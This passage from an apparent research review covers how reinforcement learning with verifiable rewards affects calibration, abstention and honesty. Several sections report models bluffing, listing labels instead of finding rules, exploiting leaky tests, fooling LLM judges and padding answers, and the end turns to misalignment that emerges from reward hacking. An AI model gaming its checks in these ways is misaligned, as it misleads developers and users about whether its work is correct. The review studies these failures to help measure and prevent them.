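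Standard GRPO made too many extreme forecasts on this task, putting 39.3% of them below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that share fell to 7.9%. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same problem when they trained a model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. With the same proper scoring rule as the reward, calibration error was 0.29 under standard GRPO and at most 0.04 under PPO or under GRPO without that division.

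A group of two forecasts shows why. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model samples forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9. Under the logarithmic score that Bereket and Leskovec used, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.25 higher than the 0.7 forecast if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.15 lower, so the score correctly favors 0.7. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, which removes the larger penalty for being wrong. The 0.9 forecast then wins 70% of the time and gets an average advantage of +0.4, so training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

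Later work extends the method to models that look for their own evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that earlier forecasters learned from information collected in advance, so training never improved how they searched. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let a model search the web during training, using filters to keep out leaked outcomes. Training with a Brier reward improved the model's calibration by 30–40%, and the model learned to search less. Its Brier score on 265 questions was 0.254 (lower is better), compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, but a forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

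### Where the overconfidence comes from

Damani and colleagues blame answer-only scoring for the overconfidence of RLVR models. Their comparison is slightly confounded, because their RLVR model never had to state a confidence during training. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by having every model write both an answer and a confidence during training. A checker marked the answer, and only the reward formula differed between runs. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, and formulas that penalized overconfidence more heavily mostly produced less of it. So training with a checker doesn't have to make a model overconfident.

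Answer-only scoring may not be what creates the overconfidence, because it doesn't directly reward or penalize the confidence a model states. Stated confidence can stay as inflated as it was before training, or drift as the rest of the model changes, and in Zeng and colleagues' comparison it improved. Training does directly change token probabilities, because it makes rewarded answers more probable. That may be why Ma and colleagues found that the two measures moved in opposite directions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't explain overconfident statements under plain RLVR, where stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, but it can undermine an attempt to correct them.

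RLCR's formula could also use a judge's verdicts, but the model would then learn to predict those verdicts. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 65% of its answers, so the model gets the most reward by stating 65% confidence. A test suite that passes all correct programs and half of the wrong ones would have the same effect. In both cases, the model's stated confidence would match how often the grader accepts its answers, but would be more than twice its chance of being right.

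## Experiments on guessing and admitting ignorance

Declining to answer is different from answering with low confidence, and plain 0-or-1 scoring never rewards declining. Several experiments have tested whether the resulting habit of guessing spreads to questions that have no answer.

### Training on problems that all have answers

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and any other response earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply also earned 0.

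The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems to make them unanswerable. It could remove a necessary fact, make such a fact vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or delete the question. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the rewrites to be unanswerable, though they agreed with each other only moderately. All 246 rewritten problems in the test set had passed a human check.

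All four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after training. They weren't good at refusing them before training either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

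| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Accuracy, grade-school mathematics | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

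The smallest model hardly learned to refuse from this mixture, but its refusal rate reached about 90% when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy mostly fell slightly on the easier test and fell more on the competition problems, of which there were only 40.

So a checker can teach a model to decline if the training set includes unanswerable problems labelled as such. Song and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, since training on mathematics raised refusals on factual questions. These figures don't adequately support that conclusion.

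The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

### Preference training and RLVR on the same questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary details, along with ordinary answerable ones. A reply could count as an abstention if it said "I don't know", gave a caveat or asked for clarification. A small Llama model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

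They also tested the checkpoints that the Tulu 3 team saved after each training stage. The table shows how often each checkpoint abstained when it should have, and its accuracy on answerable questions.

| | After example answers | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, abstention | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| 8B model, accuracy | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| 70B model, abstention | 57% | 67% | 66% |
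| 70B model, accuracy | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Preference training raised abstention by 10 points in both models, and RLVR lowered it by 1 or 2. Kirichenko and colleagues call the drop a surprising degradation, but it is small. The stages also used different prompts and started from different checkpoints. Tulu's training data included the training split of one of the benchmark's datasets, so some of the earlier improvement may have come from training on similar questions.

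This is the closest these studies come to comparing approval with a checker. None of them trains one copy of a model on a judge's approval and another copy on a checker's verdicts, using the same unanswerable questions. This gap matters because a judge could reward "I don't know" as candid or penalize it as unhelpful, and the Tulu figures can't show which is more common.

The benchmark's best-known result is a much larger drop in abstention, averaging 24 points, in two models fine-tuned for reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, compared with 46% for a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For Qwen2.5 32B and its reasoning version, s1.1, the figures were 71% and 43%. Both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. They had learned by imitating written reasoning, not from a checker's rewards, so the result is only indirect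 evidence about RLVR. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, abstained on 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave s1.1 a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another.

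### When bluffing pays better than trying

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) try to predict before training whether a reward will teach a model to bluff. They study rewards that give credit for one kind of claim without verifying it. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input that makes the program fail, a checker can confirm the bug. Tests can't confirm "correct", because some untested input might still fail. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it will therefore also be rewarded for that answer on some buggy programs. On those programs, answering "correct" is a bluff, while answering "buggy" and proposing an input is an attempt.

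Let $b$ be the pay for a bluff, $r$ the pay for a successful attempt, and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. If $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

Training favours attempts when $pr/b$ is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. A developer can measure $p$ on the starting model, and so predict which of the two training will favour before it begins. The ratio also implies that rewarding only confirmed claims, which sets $b$ to zero, shouldn't teach bluffing. In the runs that used such a reward, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout.

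Most of the tests used logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts and if-then rules and asks whether a conclusion follows. The model supports "yes" with a proof, or "no" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either one. To imitate the coding problem, Bottman and Oblomkov gave "yes" a reward of 0.6 even without a valid proof. They measured honesty as how often the model said "no" when the conclusion did not follow.

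In one set of runs, a successful attempt received a reward of 0.737. The starting model's attempts succeeded 77% of the time, so their average reward was 0.57, slightly less than the reward for a bluff. In a group of eight answers with two bluffs, each bluff gets an average advantage of +0.023 and each attempt gets −0.008, so bluffs become more common. But the checker rewards an attempt only if it is valid, so training also makes the attempts better. Once more than 81% succeed, the average reward for an attempt exceeds that for a bluff, and training starts to favour honesty. The "race" in the title refers to whether attempts improve enough before they disappear.

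To test whether improvement affects honesty, the researchers replaced the checker in some runs with a lottery that rewarded "no" at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better attempts did not increase it. The table shows honesty at the end of training, after 100 or 160 steps.

| Puzzles | $pr/b$ | With the checker | With the lottery |
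|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.80 | 0% in three runs | 0% |
| Easier | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Easier | 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| Easier | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| Harder | 0.92 | 20%, 36% and 47% | 0–0.2% in three runs |

At a ratio of 0.95, the model lost much of its honesty and then recovered it in every run with the checker, including one in which honesty had fallen to 6%. The success rate on fresh puzzles rose from 77% to 86–87%. Avoiding hard puzzles explained only about 1 point of a 12-point rise in the model's success rate during training.

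#### The pull from the other puzzles

Another process pushes the model towards bluffing early in training. On puzzles where the conclusion does follow, "yes" is the right answer, and learning to say it there makes the model more likely to say it everywhere. With this effect included, a training step increases honesty when

$$\tilde p\,r > b\,(1+\kappa),\qquad \kappa=\frac{s\,c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

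Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards puzzles where the model still gives both answers. $W_t$ measures how undecided the model is on puzzles where "yes" is a bluff, and $W_o$ measures the same for puzzles where "yes" is right. $c$ is how much more reward "yes" gets than "no" when "yes" is right. The coupling $s$ measures how strongly an update on one kind of puzzle affects answers on the other.

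The ratio therefore has to exceed $1+\kappa$ instead of 1. For the easier puzzles, $1+\kappa$ was about 3.7 at the start. Within 20 steps, the model had mostly settled on "yes" where it was right and $\kappa$ had fallen close to zero, which brought the threshold close to 1. In runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to 94–98%.

The dip was much worse on real code. At a ratio of 1.25, which was supposedly on the safe side, the share of buggy programs that a Qwen coding model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped training at step 30 would have had a model that called every buggy program in the test correct. Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip, but the model then called every correct program buggy too.

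#### How well the prediction holds

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple threshold in seven combinations of model and task. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honesty of 20% or less. A run could avoid collapse without staying honest, as two code runs with a ratio of 1.25 did, ending at 39% and 49% honesty. Below 1, the threshold is too pessimistic, because a model can still win the race.

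They therefore built a simulation of the race and fitted its constants to runs at other ratios. For the easier puzzles, it predicted that a run with the checker would have no chance of ending honest at a ratio of 0.80, a 15–59% chance at 0.93, and a near-certain chance at 0.95. In the actual runs, none of three ended honest at 0.80, one of two did at 0.93, and all four did at 0.95. The simulation was less accurate about the level of honesty. It predicted 93% at 0.95, but the runs ended at 68–85%.

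Before the runs on the harder puzzles at 0.92 finished, they forecast that each of the three runs had a 4–13% chance of ending honest. None did, but this was a fairly easy test because the simple threshold predicts the same result. They also forecast that the checker would still keep honesty above the lottery's level. This forecast was more informative, and it held from step 60 onwards.

Rewarding attempts too much causes the opposite error. After training at a ratio of 3, two code models caught 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Under the fuller theory, the upper limit for the ratio was about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both models were about as accurate on correct programs after training as before.

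All of these models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and most of the code results come from one run per setting. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They calculate that standard GRPO would lower the threshold on the easier puzzles from 1 to about 0.77, but they didn't train any models with it.

The collapsed models still distinguished internally between puzzles with a valid conclusion and puzzles without one. Given one of each, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning on the easier puzzles scored the puzzle with a valid conclusion higher 92–99% of the time. This supports calling the behavior "bluffing". However, at its original cutoff, the probe classed 55–98% of the puzzles without a valid conclusion as having one, so the internal signal had shifted in the same direction as the answers.

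### Charging for wrong answers

The same comparison applies to "I don't know", except that declining to answer is now the option with a certain score. Under error penalties like those Kalai and colleagues proposed, where a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

TruthRL, a method that Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, answering scores better than declining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. The checker still compares the answer with a reference, and only the scores change.

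Bottman and Oblomkov tried several penalties on grade-school word problems. Their starting model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so the predicted threshold was a penalty of $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 6% |
| 9.4 | at least 99% in both runs |

The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.9 because its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past 75%, the level above which answering earns more reward than declining. At 9.4, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It would have kept answering those if it had judged each problem separately, but it had learned a single policy for all problems.

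These results suggest that TruthRL's penalty of 1 would have little effect on a model that is usually right, but could make a model decline to answer too often on harder questions. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 method called KARL, whose developers found that, early in training, a fixed three-valued reward locked the model into abstaining too often.

### Declining too often

A model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show that a model has become more useful or knows its own limits. The models in AbstentionBench rarely abstained on answerable questions in most of the datasets, so excessive abstention wasn't their main fault, but it became a serious problem when researchers trained models to abstain.

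In their first design for *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model how confident it had to be before answering each question, and set the penalty for errors to match. They drew the required confidence at random, so about one question in ten carried a penalty of 9 points or more. The stated requirement had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

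In their second design, the model answered every question during training and stated its confidence, and the reward was equivalent to RLCR's. After training, a rule replaced the answer with "I don't know" whenever the stated confidence was below the user's chosen threshold. Because only this rule handles declining, the model practises on every question, and users can change the threshold without retraining it.

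The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, with the threshold at 50%. The last column counts right answers the model gave and wrong answers it withheld, so errors and unnecessary refusals both lower the score.

| | Accuracy if it answers everything | Right decisions about answering |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Plain RLVR | 36.1% | 38.8% |
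| Confidence also rewarded | 39.5% | 78.2% |

The model in the last row would have scored 60.5% by declining every problem, so caution alone can't explain its 78.2%. The plain RLVR model would have scored higher than it did if it had declined them all. Rewarding confidence didn't reduce accuracy here or on two AIME competitions, where accuracy was 75.5% with the reward and 70.5% without it in 2024, and 62.1% and 60.8% in 2025.

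Plain correctness rewards can also produce a good estimate of when the model is right, even if the model doesn't state it. Wu and colleagues used the reward predicted by PPO's value network as the model's confidence. This gave 79.7% right decisions on BeyondAIME but only 23.6% on the factual questions in SimpleQA.

The model trained to state its confidence did better on SimpleQA, although it was trained only on mathematics. It answered correctly or rightly declined on 54.0% of the questions, compared with 14.2% for the starting model. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects, but the transfer was far from complete. The model could correctly answer only about 6% of the questions, so it would have scored 94% by declining them all. It still gave wrong answers to at least 40%.

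## Experiments in which wrong answers pass the check

Some wrong answers pass a checker, but most of the experiments so far treated the checker's verdict as the truth. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it rewards 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so about 29% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

The same error rate matters much more on hard questions. When only 1% of the answers are right, 91% of the answers the checker rewards are wrong, compared with 2% when 80% are right.

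Checkers also reject some right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use a single number that covers both kinds of error. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

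The checker in the example has a $J$ of 0.9. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group, so $J$ determines how strongly training favours right answers. When $J$ is zero, the reward carries no information about which answers are right, and when it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

If the errors are random, a positive $J$ mostly means slower learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the flips. A Llama model, however, collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Even purely random rewards can appear to work. In another experiment, they raised a Qwen mathematics model's accuracy by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree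 about why. One explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems.

A model can learn to cause checker errors that depend on what it writes, but not random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. With a different trigger, it stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

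### Which mistakes checkers make

Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example when the reference is "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7–14% of right answers. Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong answers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. One audit sampled real software tasks, and for 28.5% of them an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

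Language models that compare answers with a reference also tend to accept too many answers. One such model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. But Gupta and Joshi find exceptions for every type of checker, and conclude that whether a checker accepts too many answers or too few depends on what it tests and who built it. A program that applies its rule perfectly can still accept wrong answers if the rule tests the wrong property.

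### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of some trains, each labelled as going east or west. They asked the models to write a logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested whether the rule reproduced the labels for those same trains, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

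To detect these lists, the researchers also ran each output on a copy of the task in which every train and car had a new name. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed on the renamed copy.

This also helps separate shortcuts from misunderstanding. A model that had misread the pattern would usually write a rule that failed the original check too. The instructions asked for the underlying pattern, and most models that took shortcuts wrote real rules for nearly all the easiest tasks. GPT-5 sometimes wrote a list in the form of a rule, with conditions that named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to hide the shortcut, but the outputs alone can't show whether hiding it was the purpose.

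The table shows results for some of the models. There were 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty.

| | Real rules on the 250 hardest tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
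| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the Ministral models took none. The table supports a weaker claim, because both Olmo 3 models they tested had been through RLVR and also took no shortcuts, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 is more informative because Olmo 3.1 had the same kind of training but more RLVR, although it took only 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

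Their training experiment is better evidence. They took two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from before its RLVR stage and trained one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored equally well on both checks. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy never developed a gap. A program scored both copies' answers during training, so the shortcut came from what the program tested.

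### Training on leaky tests

Many of the tests that developers use for code are unintentionally leaky, meaning that they let wrong programs through. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much this harms training, using a main analysis fixed in advance.

MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on problems they had not trained on.

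The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but made almost no difference to what the models could do. On the new problems, the models trained with the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.75 points, half the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set beforehand. However, training improved the models by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of the gain.

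Many of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones were not wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which such a program had earned a reward, and found that about 48% contained wrong code. In the rest, the extra tests were faulty, used inputs the problem didn't allow, expected a different convention or timed out. For two other model families, the share with wrong code was 45% and 63%. The extra tests have fewer gaps than the original ones, but they are still an imperfect measure of correctness.

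Training didn't lead the models to exploit the leaks more often. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share didn't rise in 800-step runs with the other two families either, though a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in one of them. Before training, the models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Sixteen samples per problem from the starting model were enough to predict where the leaks would be. On problems flagged this way, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others.

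This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 0-or-1 checker makes right answers and accepted wrong answers more common by the same factor. When both appear in a GRPO group, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't reinforce the wrong answers more than the right ones. But when every accepted program in a group fails the extra tests, only wrong programs get a positive advantage. This happened in about 12% of the groups that had any accepted program.

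Zhang's results probably differ from those of Helff and colleagues because the two kinds of error differ in how widely they can be reused. A program with a particular bug may pass the tests for one problem, but learning to write it doesn't help on the next. Listing the labels works on every train task, so each reward for it makes the model more likely to do it on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi conclude similarly from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

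### When accepted errors take over

Reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a checker accepts 50% of a model's answers before training and 60% after, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%. If the checker rejects only wrong answers, right answers fall from 35% of the total to 30%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the wrong share grows. The earlier calculation assumed that training could adjust each answer's probability separately, but in a real network all answers depend on the same parameters, so making one more likely also affects others. Let $G$ stand for right answers, $H$ for wrong answers that pass and $N$ for answers that fail. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and let $q$ be the share of accepted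 answers that are wrong. This share grows when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive if changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted errors over right answers. When it is negative, learning the task counteracts the errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows as errors become a larger share of what the checker accepts, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves once they are common. In a simple simulation, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

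Collecting more verdicts from the same checker can't solve this. Two situations can have the same checker, training and verdicts even if every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The full record of prompts, answers, rewards and parameter updates is then the same in both. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish the two situations from this record alone, and that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without making right answers less common. If right answers and accepted errors swapped places, the record would stay the same, but the correction would do the opposite of what the developer wanted.

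This is a worst-case result about what the checker's verdicts alone can establish. A person who knows the subject, or a second test such as the renaming test, provides other information about which answers are right. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are right. Their correction pushes the model away from the errors the audits find, but only in directions that don't slow the rise in acceptance. If the checker accepts every right answer, then when this correction makes errors less common, it makes right answers more common by the same amount.

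In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two places and wrong before them. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were right. When training also used audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were right. With audits of a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were right. The hint and the starting mixture made the error unusually easy to learn, so these figures don't indicate how often accuracy would collapse in ordinary training.

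### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In the leap-year example, a model that believes century years are never leap years will correctly count 24 leap years in 1801–1900, but it will also count 24 in 1901–2000, when there were 25 because 2000 was a leap year. Checking only the final answer to the first question against a reference would reward the false rule as much as the true one.

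Measuring this kind of error requires knowing which reasons are right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used access policies, sets of rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features accounted for each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible.

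The exact score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall $R$, the share of a sufficient reason that the model cited:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If three features matter and the model cites those three plus five others, precision is 0.375, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55. The researchers trained some copies of the model with this exact score and others with flawed substitutes. They then used the exact score to evaluate every copy on policies it had not trained on. Where the table has two figures, they come from separate runs.

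| What the training reward measured | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.73 |
| The exact score | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.71 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Recall without precision | 0.69 |
| A language model's reading of which features the explanation cited | 0.87 |

Rewarding right decisions taught the model almost nothing about reasons. The model already made the right decision nearly every time, so all the answers in a group earned full marks, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. Before training, the researchers had also measured how often each reward would favor the worse of two explanations. For this reward the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

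Two of the other rewards did harm. One rewarded citing enough features to determine the decision, and the other rewarded recall. Citing every feature satisfies both, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In the first run that rewarded citing enough features, the score on that reward reached 0.94 while the exact score fell to 0.67. The language model judge did no measurable damage, because it rarely ranked a worse explanation above a better one. Training with the judge produced better reasons than training with three flawed programs.

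Rewarding sufficient features also did harm in all ten runs on a second implementation, and the harm was statistically clear in seven. It was much smaller than in the original, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their exact score compares explanations with the policy's rules, so it measures whether the stated reasons are right but not how the model reached its own decision.

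In most subjects no program can compute the right reasons, so developers sometimes train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of an answer. Models can exploit these networks too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of the reward a model had gained from a process reward model disappeared when its answers were reworded, so much of the gain must have come from the wording.

#### What proof checkers fix

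Formal proofs avoid the problem of unsound steps. In a language such as Lean, a model writes a proof in full, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows, so a proof with a gap fails even if its conclusion is true.

The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and somebody has to write that statement. If a translator defines a leap year as any year divisible by four, a model can give a valid proof that there were 25 between 1801 and 1900, which is the wrong answer to the user's question.

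An audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, found such mistakes in five collections of formal problems, with 4,833 findings in total. Some statements were empty, so a model could prove them without solving the intended problem, and others were impossible to prove. A separate system automatically translated ordinary answers into Lean and then tried to prove them. About 15% of the answers that passed were wrong. With formal proof, most of the remaining risk is in the translation, which a person can review once for each problem without reading every proof.

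### Judges that can be fooled

A language model used as a judge can have weaknesses that no program would have, such as accepting an answer with no mathematical content because it sounds like a correct solution. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied which of these weaknesses a model in training will exploit. The judges in the study compared answers with a reference, so in principle they had the same task as a program that checks answers.

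The prediction is simple. A model can learn an empty answer only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewards is

$$256\times\text{how often the model writes it}\times\text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

If the model writes an empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, that answer is rewarded about 6 times per step. An empty answer that the model writes only 0.3% of the time is rewarded 0.7 times per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The model should therefore learn the first answer sooner.

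The researchers tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with seven judges. The model hardly ever produced empty answers on its own, so they first added 14 kinds of them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The kind of empty answer it exploited first had the highest expected number of rewards in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

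High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from exploitation. The model exploited a judge with 98% accuracy in all three runs, and a related judge with 93% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept certain empty answers. All the exploitation was on hard problems, where right answers are rare and GRPO gives each accepted answer a larger advantage. In control runs without added empty answers, the model never exploited the judge in 300 steps. A weakness in a judge may therefore do no harm until something else, such as contaminated training data, makes the model likely to find it.

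Rubrics give a judge more discretion and more ways to be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models graded the same answers at regular intervals. On medical questions early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. By the end, it rejected 65%. For the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

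A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel of three language models preferred its answers on 86% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The correctness scores are the language models' judgments, but all three models agreed on the direction.

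This resembles the padding in the access-policy experiment. Rewarding a model for including the right things, with little or no penalty for including wrong ones, encourages it to say more, whether a program or a judge computes the reward. The main practical difference is that a missing unit test usually affects one problem, while a judge that accepts a certain style of answer may accept it on every prompt.

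### Whether cheating spreads

Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest attempts, but a model that learns to cheat on purpose might also change how it behaves more generally. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, tested this in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat, and the model then learned to use them during reinforcement learning.

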